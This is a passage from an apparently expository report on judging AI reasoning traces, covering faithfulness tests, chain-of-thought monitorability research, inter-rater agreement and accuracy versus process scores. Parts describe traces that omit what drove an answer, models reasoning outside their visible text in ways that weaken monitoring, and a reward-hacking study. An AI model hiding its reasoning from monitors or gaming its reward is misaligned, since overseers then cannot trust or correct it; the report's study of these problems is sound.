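In all of these models, truncation changed more answers than an irrelevant remark did, by 8 to 18 percentage points, so the missing text evidently had some influence. Part of that influence may have come from the stated conclusion rather than the reasons for it, because truncation might have removed a sentence such as "Acetazolamide is the correct answer".

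Most answers stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the trace did not help produce them. The model could still see the question, so it could solve it again. After a cut, it could also write the missing steps again and use them to reach the answer.

Several of the edits were also mild. The number edit shifted one number in the trace by at most seven, and under the published rule that number could be the 2 in "Step 2". None of the edits deliberately added a false medical claim, such as a wrong contraindication. Adding one would have tested more directly whether the model followed its own text.

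The second test compared models' scores with and without written reasoning. Across the nine open models not trained for long reasoning, asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer made a median difference of −0.4 percentage points, so written reasoning generally didn't help on these questions. Three models did much worse with it: Meditron 7B lost 15.4 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1 and Qwen2.5 7B lost 10.7. These drops are hard to explain if writing out the reasoning had no effect on the answers.

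### What survives of the audit

Small models answered medical exam questions about as well or better without reasoning, so a convincing trace next to a correct answer is no evidence that these models needed the reasoning. This finding does not depend on judging which edits a trace should mention.

The traces were also poor records of what had affected the answer. In 16.6% of cases, the answer changed after an edit that the trace did not reflect. Without Meditron, the figure is about 13%. Some of these changes may be random, as small models can change their answer after almost any rewording. Either way, the trace gives a doctor no sign that the patient's age or sex made a difference. Turpin and colleagues found much the same with their hidden cues.

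The audit does not show that traces usually fail to drive answers. It gives even less support to the claim that they usually mislead, which Xu and colleagues say their tests do not establish. The results for the closed models are weaker still, because the team did not have the stored traces and could compare only answers. The use of exam questions may also limit what the audit shows, since a model can often recognise the right option without working towards it, while a doctor with an unusual patient has no list of options. The audit found similar results for medical and general models, which is relevant to whether specialised training makes reasoning more transparent.

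A better experiment would change a fact that experts agree should reverse the answer. In the insurance case, that fact is the history of fainting. Removing it from the file should make the model behind Trace C ("illness probably caused his death") switch its answer to payment and stop citing illness. An experimenter could also leave the file alone, change the trace to say the man had always been healthy, and check whether the answer matched the trace or the file.

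In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use a newer technique from Kevin Du and colleagues to measure the effect of each passage in a reasoning trace. They stop the trace at successive points, let the model finish many times from each point, and record how often it reaches the original answer. A passage counts as consequential if adding it changes that rate by more than 10 percentage points.

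At least one passage was consequential by this standard in 41.9% of the traces that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote for difficult science questions. The share was 15% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judging everyday ethical disputes. The other traces may still have influenced the answer gradually, without any one passage crossing the threshold. Still, the figures suggest that readers shouldn't assume a paragraph affected the answer because it looks important.

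### Whether a trace counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone does not explain a model's answer. For a trace to count as a faithful explanation, they ask that:

- each step makes a difference, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer
- the answer depends on the reasoning and not on something else, such as a hint
- the trace discloses every important cause, though not every internal calculation
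- the reasoning is sound by the standards of its field.

The last requirement is odd. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strict, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more convincingly that a faithful account of bad reasoning should look bad. If the model behind Trace A overlooked the fainting and followed the three conditions to the wrong answer, Trace A describes its reasoning faithfully.

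Their complaint is partly about other researchers. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, published between April 2024 and June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting the model's actual computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance. These samples are small and were classified by a language model, so they give only a rough idea of each field, but they do show that the assumption is common in medicine.

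Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take the opposing position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July, the same month as the first version of Barez and colleagues' argument. They call readable reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety because people can monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they accept that such monitoring is imperfect and that the opportunity may not last.

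The main reason for optimism is that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. If a task needs more sequential operations than a transformer can do in one pass, the model has to put intermediate results in the trace, and its answer depends on them. On this view, a model could answer the mountain-sickness question from memory and add any trace, but it could not value a company from 40 pages of accounts without writing down some of its working.

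The positions in the two papers are closer than the titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Barez and colleagues recommend that people continue to use traces for communication and monitoring, as long as they test faithfulness before claiming that a trace explains the model. Korbak and colleagues want to monitor models, which requires a trace to contain useful evidence about what the model will do but not to explain the model.

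Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this difference precise. Let X be the question, Z the trace and Y some property of the output, such as whether it recommends payment. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the question. If δ is the most that reading the trace can add to a monitor's accuracy, then

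0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

A trace therefore helps predict Y only if it contains information about Y, but it can contain that information without having produced the answer. Trace A ends with the statement that all three conditions hold, so a reader can predict that the model will recommend payment. The reader could predict this just as well if the model had reached that answer before writing the trace. Anwar and colleagues note that when a task needs written reasoning, the trace and output are guaranteed to be linked, but that an explanation written afterwards can create the same link. Even a real link does not guarantee that the trace covers the property being monitored.

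The evidence on hard tasks is also mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments by Scott Emmons and colleagues in which traces were easier to monitor on tasks that required written reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of training on problems with checkable answers, found consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks. Both findings can be right, because a task can be hard without needing a long chain of steps. A rare diagnosis, for example, may be hard only because few doctors have heard of it, and a model has to recall it rather than work it out. The medical audit provides little evidence about the argument, since its models did not need written reasoning to answer its questions.

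### Newer models and training

What counts as a hard task also changes as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models reason without a written trace and how far they can control what their traces contain. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without a written trace, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect traces to become less informative as models become more capable. draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026) collects further evidence that models better at predicting text can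 do more without a written trace.

TNW (2026) reported in September that researchers who had co-written the 2025 position paper were publicly disagreeing over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI does not release the raw traces.

For a hospital or law firm, the trend means that the results of a faithfulness test apply only to the model tested. If an older model had to write out the steps of a drug calculation to get it right, those steps were probably part of how it reached the answer. A newer model might do the same calculation internally and write similar steps for the reader. Its answer might be more reliable, but the steps would be weaker evidence of how it got there.

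Training can also make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model when its output was more probable given its own trace than given other traces for the same question. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which cut costs but left out reasoning. Training with the new reward then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions, as scored by a model judge, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three other training methods and reports that its scores also generally improved, by amounts that varied between models.

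There is less evidence that the reasoning also came to matter more to the answer. After Anwar and colleagues' training, the share of traces with at least one consequential passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5% for the original model and from 37.4% to 41.9% for the shortened one. Both increases have overlapping margins of error, and the traces also became longer, so each had more chances to contain such a passage. The training rewards any text that helps to predict the output, so a model could earn more reward by stating its conclusion more clearly. In the insurance case, a trace with the decision to pay in its first line would score well even if it omitted both the fainting and whatever had led the model to favour payment.

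## How reliable expert raters and model judges are

Most of the process scores described so far depend on how an expert or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) assesses a trace. When two raters give the same trace very different scores, those scores partly reflect differences between the raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two lawyers each sort 100 traces into sound and unsound, and they agree on 86. Whether that is good depends on how often they would agree by chance. If each lawyer calls half the traces sound, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If each calls 90 of them sound, they would agree on about 82, because both say "sound" so often.

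Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lawyers' kappa is 0.72 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, although they agree on 86 traces in both. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two raters.

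Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can weight each disagreement by its size, often by squaring the gap between scores, so that a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. They commonly recommend an alpha above 0.67. Some studies use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated.

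An ordinary correlation is a weaker test than any of these because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scored every trace two points higher than the lawyers did would correlate perfectly with them.

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Two lawyers whose marking list contains only the policy's three conditions would agree that Trace A covers everything, and both would miss the fainting. Two doctors who both favour long answers would also agree with each other.

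### Experts scoring whole explanations

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had language models predict from hospital records whether patients would die in hospital or return within 30 days of leaving. Five clinicians then used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the reasoning of the best model for each task. The table gives the average scores, with Fleiss' kappa in brackets.

| Prediction and material | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
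|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from structured records | 3.41 (0.79) | 4.14 (0.26) | 4.03 (0.57) |
| Readmission, from structured records | 3.60 (0.41) | 4.30 (0.67) | 4.05 (0.35) |
| Death, from discharge summaries | 4.30 (0.59) | 4.60 (0.37) | 4.65 (0.43) |
| Readmission, from discharge summaries | 2.80 (0.72) | 3.93 (0.55) | 3.13 (0.66) |

The lowest and highest kappas, 0.26 and 0.79, come from the same clinicians on the same task. Across the four tasks, kappa averaged 0.63 for accuracy and 0.46 for reasoning. Agreement was probably higher on accuracy because a clinician can check a stated blood pressure against the record, while completeness depends on what each clinician thinks an explanation should contain. The 0.26 may also understate how closely the clinicians agreed, because Fleiss' kappa in its usual form treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, and most of those scores were close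 to 4.

The clinicians also listed errors in 100 cases, and Zhu and colleagues counted an error if at least one clinician reported it, so the clinicians did not have to agree. Zhu and colleagues conclude that flawed logic is the defining fault when a model underestimates a patient's risk, but the sample contained only one case of underestimation.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, took more care over the rating itself. DeepSeek R1 wrote reasoning for 200 fertility patients under three prompts: instructions alone, instructions with five brief examples picked at random, and instructions with six detailed examples chosen by physicians. Two physicians practised on ten cases together. They then scored all 600 traces separately, in random order and without knowing which prompt had produced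 which trace. They used three five-point scales:

- logical coherence and clarity
- use and coverage of key information
- plausibility and clinical accuracy.

Traces written with the detailed examples scored 4.56, 4.66 and 4.18 on these scales. Those written from instructions alone scored 4.18, 4.30 and 3.85.

Liu and colleagues measure agreement between the physicians mainly by how often their scores were within one point of each other, which was between 88% and 100% of the time. They give kappa less weight because it tends to be low when nearly all scores are 4 or 5. They are right about kappa, as the example of the two lawyers who called 90 traces sound shows, but their own measure can overstate agreement. Two raters who only ever give 4 or 5 are always within one point of each other, even if they choose between the two scores at random.

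The average scores differed between prompts, even though the physicians could not see the prompts. This is better evidence that the scores are meaningful, because random scoring would not have produced those differences. But the study took place at a single centre, so the physicians may have favoured reasoning that resembled their colleagues'.

The model received the real diagnosis and treatment plan and had to write reasoning that led to them, so the scores measure how well it justified someone else's decision. It sometimes failed to justify the plan it was given. In one case, both partners carried a harmful gene variant and needed their embryos tested. That test requires injecting a single sperm into each egg, because stray DNA would otherwise contaminate the result. Without the detailed examples, the model argued that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's sperm was normal.

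GPT-4o scored the same traces on the same three scales, and its averages for every prompt fell between 3.96 and 4.00. It gave nearly every trace a 4, so its scores did not reflect the differences the physicians had seen. However, a judge that always gives a 4 still agrees with every physician who gives a 3, 4 or 5 under the within-one-point standard.

### High scores and critical comments

In *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026), five Austrian physiotherapists disagreed even more when they rated the work of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek R1 on five published cases of low-back pain. The models had to summarise their reasoning step by step because some of their raw traces were not available. The median scores were 8 or 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 for every model, task and quality.

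The intraclass correlation across all ratings was only 0.12. For conceptual reasoning, the study's main measure, it was 0.00, even though the raters had the most detailed instructions for that item. Both figures are for the average of five raters. The overall 0.12 implies about 0.03 for a single rater, so one physiotherapist's score was almost no help in predicting another's score for the same answer.

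Agreement between raters was low partly because the scores hardly varied. If three models all do well, there is little real difference between them for raters to agree on. Knauer and colleagues also point to the profession's lack of consensus on treating back pain. One of the five raters never scored conceptual reasoning, and some reported that the instructions were unclear.

The physiotherapists' written comments identified faults that a score of 8 or 9 does not show. They praised all three models for clear structure but criticised their logic. Gemini first attributed the pain to a slipped disc and then to a joint problem, without mentioning its earlier hypothesis. o3 listed tests without linking them to each other. DeepSeek R1 proposed to reduce a patient's fear of movement but also told the patient to brace the abdomen, which the raters considered contradictory.

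The physiotherapists' comments differed most from the models' reasoning on what the study calls intuition, the quick recognition of patterns that comes with experience. They wrote that they would keep several explanations open and try three or four useful treatments, whereas the models offered long lists. Readers can check these differences in the text. The complaint that the models lacked a "gut feeling" is harder to assess, because the raters knew they were reading AI output and had no human-written answers to compare it with. The study also asked the raters directly for weaknesses, so the fact that they found some does not prove that their scores were too generous.

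### Describing what each score means

One way to make ratings more consistent is to describe what earns each score. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, have drafted such a scheme at King's College London. They published it in September and revised it in October. It has seven domains:

1. factual accuracy and groundedness
2. the quality of the reasoning process
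3. diagnostic reasoning
4. reasoning about time, such as trends in test results
5. handling of uncertainty
6. clinical safety
7. communication.

Most domains have several parts, each scored from 1 to 5 with descriptions of the scores, called anchors. The second domain, for example, has separate scales for validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness. As in this report's definitions, reasoning is valid if a clinician could defend it, and strict entailment is not required. The efficiency scale penalises repetition that obscures the important points, but not length itself.

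Safety also gets a separate flag. Before anyone reads the models' answers, the people who write a case specify which actions or omissions would be dangerous. An answer that makes one of these errors is flagged, and high scores elsewhere cannot cancel the flag. A version for the insurance case could flag any trace that failed to consider the fainting, including Trace A.

Jiang and colleagues limit the scheme to what they call *expressed* clinical reasoning, the reasoning visible in the response, and do not treat a score as evidence of how the model reached its answer. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when using the scheme, whether it measures what it should, or whether it is useful in practice.

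Trace A fits a score of 2 out of 5 for completeness because it omits one critical point, the fainting, that changes the conclusion. Raters might disagree about its score for validity, where a 4 requires the available evidence to support every important inference. One rater might accept that food in the airway supports "external", while another might object that the file contains contrary evidence. Jiang and colleagues ask raters to record each error once and to lower a second score only for a separate consequence, but raters still have to decide what counts as separate.

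Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, plan to test a similar scheme. Their instrument, REACT-AI, has 13 parts, with written descriptions of what the scores mean. Experts and model judges will both score 180 answers to five urgent-care cases, from six models with extended reasoning switched off and on. No model judge will score a model from its own family, because judges can give related models higher scores. Agha and colleagues cite a medical chat benchmark on which this bias shifted scores by as much as 10 points.

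The judges will score 3,600 answers to 100 new cases by themselves if their agreement with the experts reaches a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. The team will also report a separate correlation, but it will not count towards the decision.

There are no results yet, and the team expects them in winter 2027. By June 2026 it had collected 173 sets of answers from medical students but had not opened them, generated any AI answers or recruited the expert comparison group. People may also find it hard to meet the standard set for the judges. When seven clinician-educators used an earlier version of the instrument on simulated cases, their weighted kappa was 0.56.

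### Giving the judge an expert's list

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, relied on specific points instead of general descriptions. They built MedThink-Bench by selecting 500 difficult questions from ten public medical collections, covering areas from pharmacology to ethics. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement, to produce a reference rationale.

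The judge, GPT-4o-mini, works through the list one step at a time:

1. It receives the question, the model's whole trace and a single step from the experts' list.
2. It decides whether the trace adequately supports that step, yes or no.
3. It repeats this for every step on the list.
4. The score is the share of steps that received a yes.

The trace can therefore cover the steps in any order, and it can split or merge them.

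Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions, and medical experts scored their traces. Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of automatic score with the experts' scores. The ranges in the table cover the twelve models. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank the models identically and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Automatic score | Correlation with experts | Match with experts' ranking |
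|---|---|---|
| Model judge with the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Same judge without the steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Similarity of wording to the experts' steps | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Without the list, the judge had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many of them the trace contained. Its average scores were between 0.82 and 0.91, higher than the experts' averages of 0.45 to 0.76. GPT-4o similarly overrated the fertility traces. With the list, GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents, while the experts took nearly 62 hours.

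The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the list. The paper describes the experts' task both as deciding for themselves how many steps each question needed and as checking whether each step on the prepared list was present. If they did the latter, only the judge with the list was doing the same task as the experts.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's scores were right in absolute terms, but the average scores suggest that they were close. The experts gave MedGemma 27B an average of 0.759, and the judge gave it 0.769. Med42 70B, the lowest-scoring model, got 0.453 from the experts and 0.482 from the judge. The judge still made mistakes on individual steps. The experts had not credited about 15% of the steps it credited, and it missed about 16% of the steps they had credited. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that the model being evaluated had tried and later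 rejected.

The choice of judge also affected the scores. The average for Llama 3.3 70B's traces stayed near 0.54 with larger judges, but three small Llama judges, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave it between 0.70 and 0.89. A list therefore helps only if the judge can tell whether a trace contains the point.

The models ranked very differently on reasoning than on accuracy. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, had the best reasoning score but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score than both MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, another medical model, which answered 49% correctly.

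Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong answers with partly good reasoning and right answers with bad reasoning. Both occur, but the scoring method may also contribute. Like the coverage score for case reports, it deducts nothing for extra statements, even false ones. o3 is also at a disadvantage because its full trace is hidden, and the explanation it shows may leave out steps it took.

Some of the models had probably been trained on the questions. A test suggested that MedGemma's training data included about a quarter of them, the highest share of any model tested. On 200 questions that did not appear to be in any model's training data, MedGemma's accuracy fell noticeably, while the reasoning scores barely changed. The stable reasoning scores make sense because the physicians wrote their lists of steps for this study, so the models could not have memorised them.

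### Lawyers and judges marking the same issues

Lee and colleagues tested their issue lists from Korean judgments in a similar way. Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups that could not confer, marked traces on 44 cases with 300 issues in total. For each issue, they recorded whether the trace covered it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. They were not asked to rate the reasoning overall, and they did not know how their marks would be converted into a score.

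Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups' total scores was 0.87, which is very high. Alpha between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.74, so some of these judges fell just short of the usual threshold of 0.67. Alpha with the lawyers was 0.53 for Gemma 3 12B and only 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B.

These figures are for the whole LEGIT score, half of which depends on whether the trace predicted the court's final order. Lawyers can check that by comparing two lines of text. Agreement on those five points raises alpha when it is calculated with squared differences, so agreement on the reasoning alone may well have been lower.

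The model judges were more lenient than the lawyers, even though the instructions told the lawyers to be lenient about coverage. The judges often gave credit for a legal concept that resembled the one on the list but was different, and they rarely rejected a point that the lawyers had accepted. For example, a judge might give a trace credit for "external" because it discussed whether the man's death was *unexpected*, whereas a lawyer would know that a death from illness can also be unexpected.

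In some model families, the smaller judge was stricter. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, was stricter than GPT-4.1, and its ratings were closer to the lawyers'. But the small Llama judges of the medical traces were the most lenient, so size alone does not predict whether a judge will be too strict or too lenient.

Lee and colleagues also compared the lists with the more common method of giving the whole trace a single score. For this they gave the judges the full court judgment and descriptions of what deserved a 0, 3, 7 or 10. Every pair of judges agreed less on the single score than when they marked issue by issue. Having the right information was evidently not enough, and dividing the task into small questions helped. However, the experiment compared the judges only with each other, and judges that are all too lenient can agree and still be wrong. The lists' advantage may also come partly from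 the final order, which carried half of the points and was easy for all the judges to agree on.

### When the trace persuades the judge

A judge must read the trace to score it, but reading it can make the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten judges whether answers to general-knowledge and maths questions were correct, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with its trace.

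One set contained 500 simple factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. The table converts these into separate shares of the wrong answers and the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with trace | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with trace |
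|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted nearly every answer when it was shown the reasoning trace. In one example, a model wrongly named the girl in a Green Day music video and built a consistent story on that mistake, and weak judges accepted its answer.

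The strong judges rejected more answers when they saw the trace, which made them more accurate on balance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts were right 84% of the time with the trace and 75.8% without it. But it also rejected nearly half of the right answers, perhaps because their traces sounded hesitant. On questions that required combining several facts, rejecting more answers made DeepSeek-V3.1 slightly less accurate as a judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

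Easy questions can hide this problem. On a set of school maths problems where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's verdicts improved from 75.2% to 94.6% correct when it was given the traces. It accepted 99% of the answers, which gives high accuracy when almost all of them are right.

Although the title mentions long reasoning, these comparisons vary whether the judge sees a trace, not how long the trace is. Another experiment suggests that length alone does not persuade judges. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into traces, which made them longer and less fluent, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answers. Replacing those facts with false ones strengthened the effect. Judges therefore respond to both truth and fluency, and a fluent trace can be wrong. The study did not include medical or legal questions, where a weak judge would probably be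 even less able to spot a false premise.

### When the judge knows less than the model

The judges did best when a physician or a court had already decided which points mattered and the judge had only to recognise them. Anyone setting up such a system should ask for a yes or no on one point at a time, decide which omissions are dangerous before reading any answers, and use a judge from a different model family. They should also have experts score a sample, and should report both the judge's agreement with those experts and the range of scores it used, since the range would show if a judge gave every answer a 4.

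Evaluation still needs someone who knows more than the model. Suppose a strong model argued that the insurer must pay because a clause nobody had noticed treats fainting as an accident. A judge with the four-point list would give the argument no credit. Without the list, the judge would have to decide whether the argument was right, and a weaker model is likely to accept it because it reads well.

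Such a judge could still usefully check that the clause exists and that the trace quotes it correctly, much as model judges in an earlier study caught more errors in an agent's work when they had the patient's records. But it could not reliably tell whether a court would accept this reading of the clause. A human expert may struggle with that too. Experts disagree even about ordinary back pain, so they are unlikely to agree about an argument that is new to all of them.

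Testing the judge against experts does not solve this either, because the test can include only traces that experts can assess. If a judge matches the experts on those, we still have to assume that it will do as well on reasoning beyond their knowledge. REACT-AI has a milder version of this problem, because its judges will qualify on five cases and then score 100 others that no human will mark.

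## Why reasoning quality is hard to separate from answer accuracy

A rater who can't follow an argument can still compare its conclusion with the answer key, and may raise or lower the argument's score depending on whether they match. If raters and model judges do this often, the process score mostly measures answer accuracy, but takes longer and costs more to collect.

### The case against relying on accuracy

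Many benchmarks that developers present as tests of reasoning report only answer accuracy. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that accuracy cannot stand in for reasoning:

1. Reasoning is a kind of search. The reasoner chooses each step in the light of the last one and stops on reaching an answer, so the number of steps depends on the problem.
2. A model can give the right answer without searching. It may have memorised the answer, or it may pick an option because certain words tend to go together.
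3. Accuracy is the same whichever of these the model did.
4. A language model cannot carry out a search of unlimited length in one pass through its layers, so it has to write intermediate results down.
5. Evaluators should therefore look for the search in the trace, and test whether its steps are valid and whether the answer depends on them.

They illustrate the second premise with a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are. A model can find the answer, "populated areas", just from the link between "people" and "populated". Familiar training material adds to the problem. A model that has seen three school maths problems of one type may have to reason about the fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 can probably solve the next one by repeating a learned pattern.

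The second and third premises are enough to show that a right answer does not prove the model reasoned. The fourth matters less for the many medical questions that a model can answer without writing anything first. The definition in the first premise also leaves out much good professional work. A dermatologist who recognises shingles at a glance has not searched for anything, but the patient still gets the right treatment.

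Nwadike and colleagues also make a more practical argument for process scores. A hospital that knows only that a model gets 75% of its cases right cannot tell whether the failures come from missing knowledge, misread notes or bad inferences, so it doesn't know what to fix.

They propose sorting claims about reasoning by the strength of the evidence. At Level 0 researchers report only answers, at Level 1 they publish traces without testing them, and at Level 2 they check the steps. The proposal includes two measures for Level 2. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid. The second is much stricter because one invalid step fails the whole trace.

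### The case for accuracy

Accuracy and reasoning quality usually rise together, and accuracy is easier to measure and leaves less room for opinion. Someone who chooses a model with 90% accuracy over one with 60% will usually get the better reasoner without reading any reasoning traces. On FINCHAIN, for example, the financial experts' marks for reasoning and for answers ranked the responses almost identically. Using an answer key also avoids disagreement between expert raters, such as the physiotherapists who hardly agreed at all.

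The argument from cost is weaker than it used to be, at least where a model judge is good enough. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score 13,500 traces for about $12. The traces came from nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, answering questions in maths, science and everyday knowledge. The judge gave each trace four marks, and the final score covers only the 10% of traces in which the answering model was most confident.

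Two of these models, a distilled DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2.5-Math, both had an accuracy of 63.6% on a set of competition maths problems, but their reasoning scores were 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100. In 34 cases, two models came within five points of each other in accuracy on the same benchmark, and in 28 of those the gap in reasoning scores was larger than the gap in accuracy. This is to be expected, because the pairs were chosen for their similar accuracy and almost any other measure would show larger gaps.

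The two figures also come from partly different outputs, because Pathak and colleagues calculated accuracy from one separate answer per question. Accuracy on the confident traces themselves is a fairer comparison. On those traces, Phi-4-Reasoning was slightly ahead of the distilled DeepSeek in accuracy (79.3% to 77.1%) but well behind in reasoning (69.7 to 88.5). Phi often solved the problem and then repeated itself at length, which lowered its marks. Repetition makes an argument tedious to read but does not necessarily make it unsound.

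Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to reasoning quality when models differ a lot, but a poor one when they are close. Rankings by reasoning and by accuracy also diverged on MedThink-Bench. An experiment with maths problems shows that how reliably a right answer indicates good reasoning depends heavily on the question's difficulty.

### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound traces

An answer can be right or wrong, and its trace can be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. Three of them appear in the insurance case.

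| | Sound trace | Unsound trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Trace C: "illness probably caused his death" | Trace B: "claims of this kind usually fail" |
| **Wrong answer** | A trace that shows the insurer need not pay, followed by the answer "the insurer pays" | Trace A: careful, but misses the fainting |

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on right answers with unsound reasoning. The team collected solutions to maths problems from twelve Qwen and Llama models, with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three of these annotators agreed.

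| Problems | Right answers checked | With an error in the trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| Olympiad level (OlympiadBench) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Olympiad level (Omni-MATH) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On school problems, a right answer almost always came with a correct solution, but on the hardest set this happened slightly less than half the time. Those problems were very hard for the models tested, which date from 2024, so current models would probably make far fewer errors on them. The pattern may still hold on problems that are hard for current models.

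The 51.8% includes some fairly mild faults, because the annotators counted a missing justification as an error, and a single error anywhere in a solution was enough to count it. They could also see the reference solutions, which could have made them too lenient with a trace that reached the correct answer or too strict with one that took a different route.

Wrong answers with sound traces are much rarer. In under 1% of the ProcessBench cases with a wrong final answer, annotators found no error in the reasoning, and the team discarded those cases. In mathematics, this should happen only if the answer key is wrong or the model's stated answer differs from the one it derived.

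Models sometimes state the wrong result. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, tested this with logical operators, which, like "and", combine two true-or-false values into one. Some of the operators had invented names, such as BLIF, which gives "true" only when the first value is true and the second is false. Each problem defined its operator in a table and asked for the result of a chain of operations.

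Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong on chains of seven operations, although every step it wrote in those 31 was correct. Its written steps were also all correct in 17 of its 19 errors on chains that mixed operators. In a repeat run with 34 errors, a program confirmed that the model had worked out "true" at the last step each time and then answered "false". When the researchers showed Claude its 31 faulty answers in new conversations and asked what the last step had produced, it gave the correct value every time.

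The errors nearly vanished with eight operations, so this looks like an odd weakness of one model. Training can produce the same fault on a much larger scale. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. When they tested the models on questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was about 26% accurate, compared with 67% for a version trained on shuffled options.

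Some of these models still worked out the right number before choosing A, but estimates of how often they did so vary with the checking method. For Qwen2.5-3B, a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the answer key found such mismatches in 19% of answers, while GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, found them in 66%. A model that always chooses A is wrong on about three quarters of shuffled questions, so good reasoning could have preceded about a quarter of its wrong answers by the program's count, and nearly all of them by the judge's. The true rate may lie in between, because the program would miss a correct result that was not the last number, and the judge also reported more mismatches than the program did in models with no such training.

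In law and medicine, a sound reasoning trace can lead to a wrong answer when the evidence available at the time supports a conclusion that later turns out to be false.

Most wrong answers come with unsound reasoning traces. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares the answers of a smaller and a larger Qwen model to the same question. Both answers are fluent, confident and equally long, but they differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer. According to the study, wrong answers typically follow this pattern, with orderly reasoning from a false premise.

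### How accuracy gets into process scores

Accuracy can affect a process score in four ways, and only the last is legitimate.

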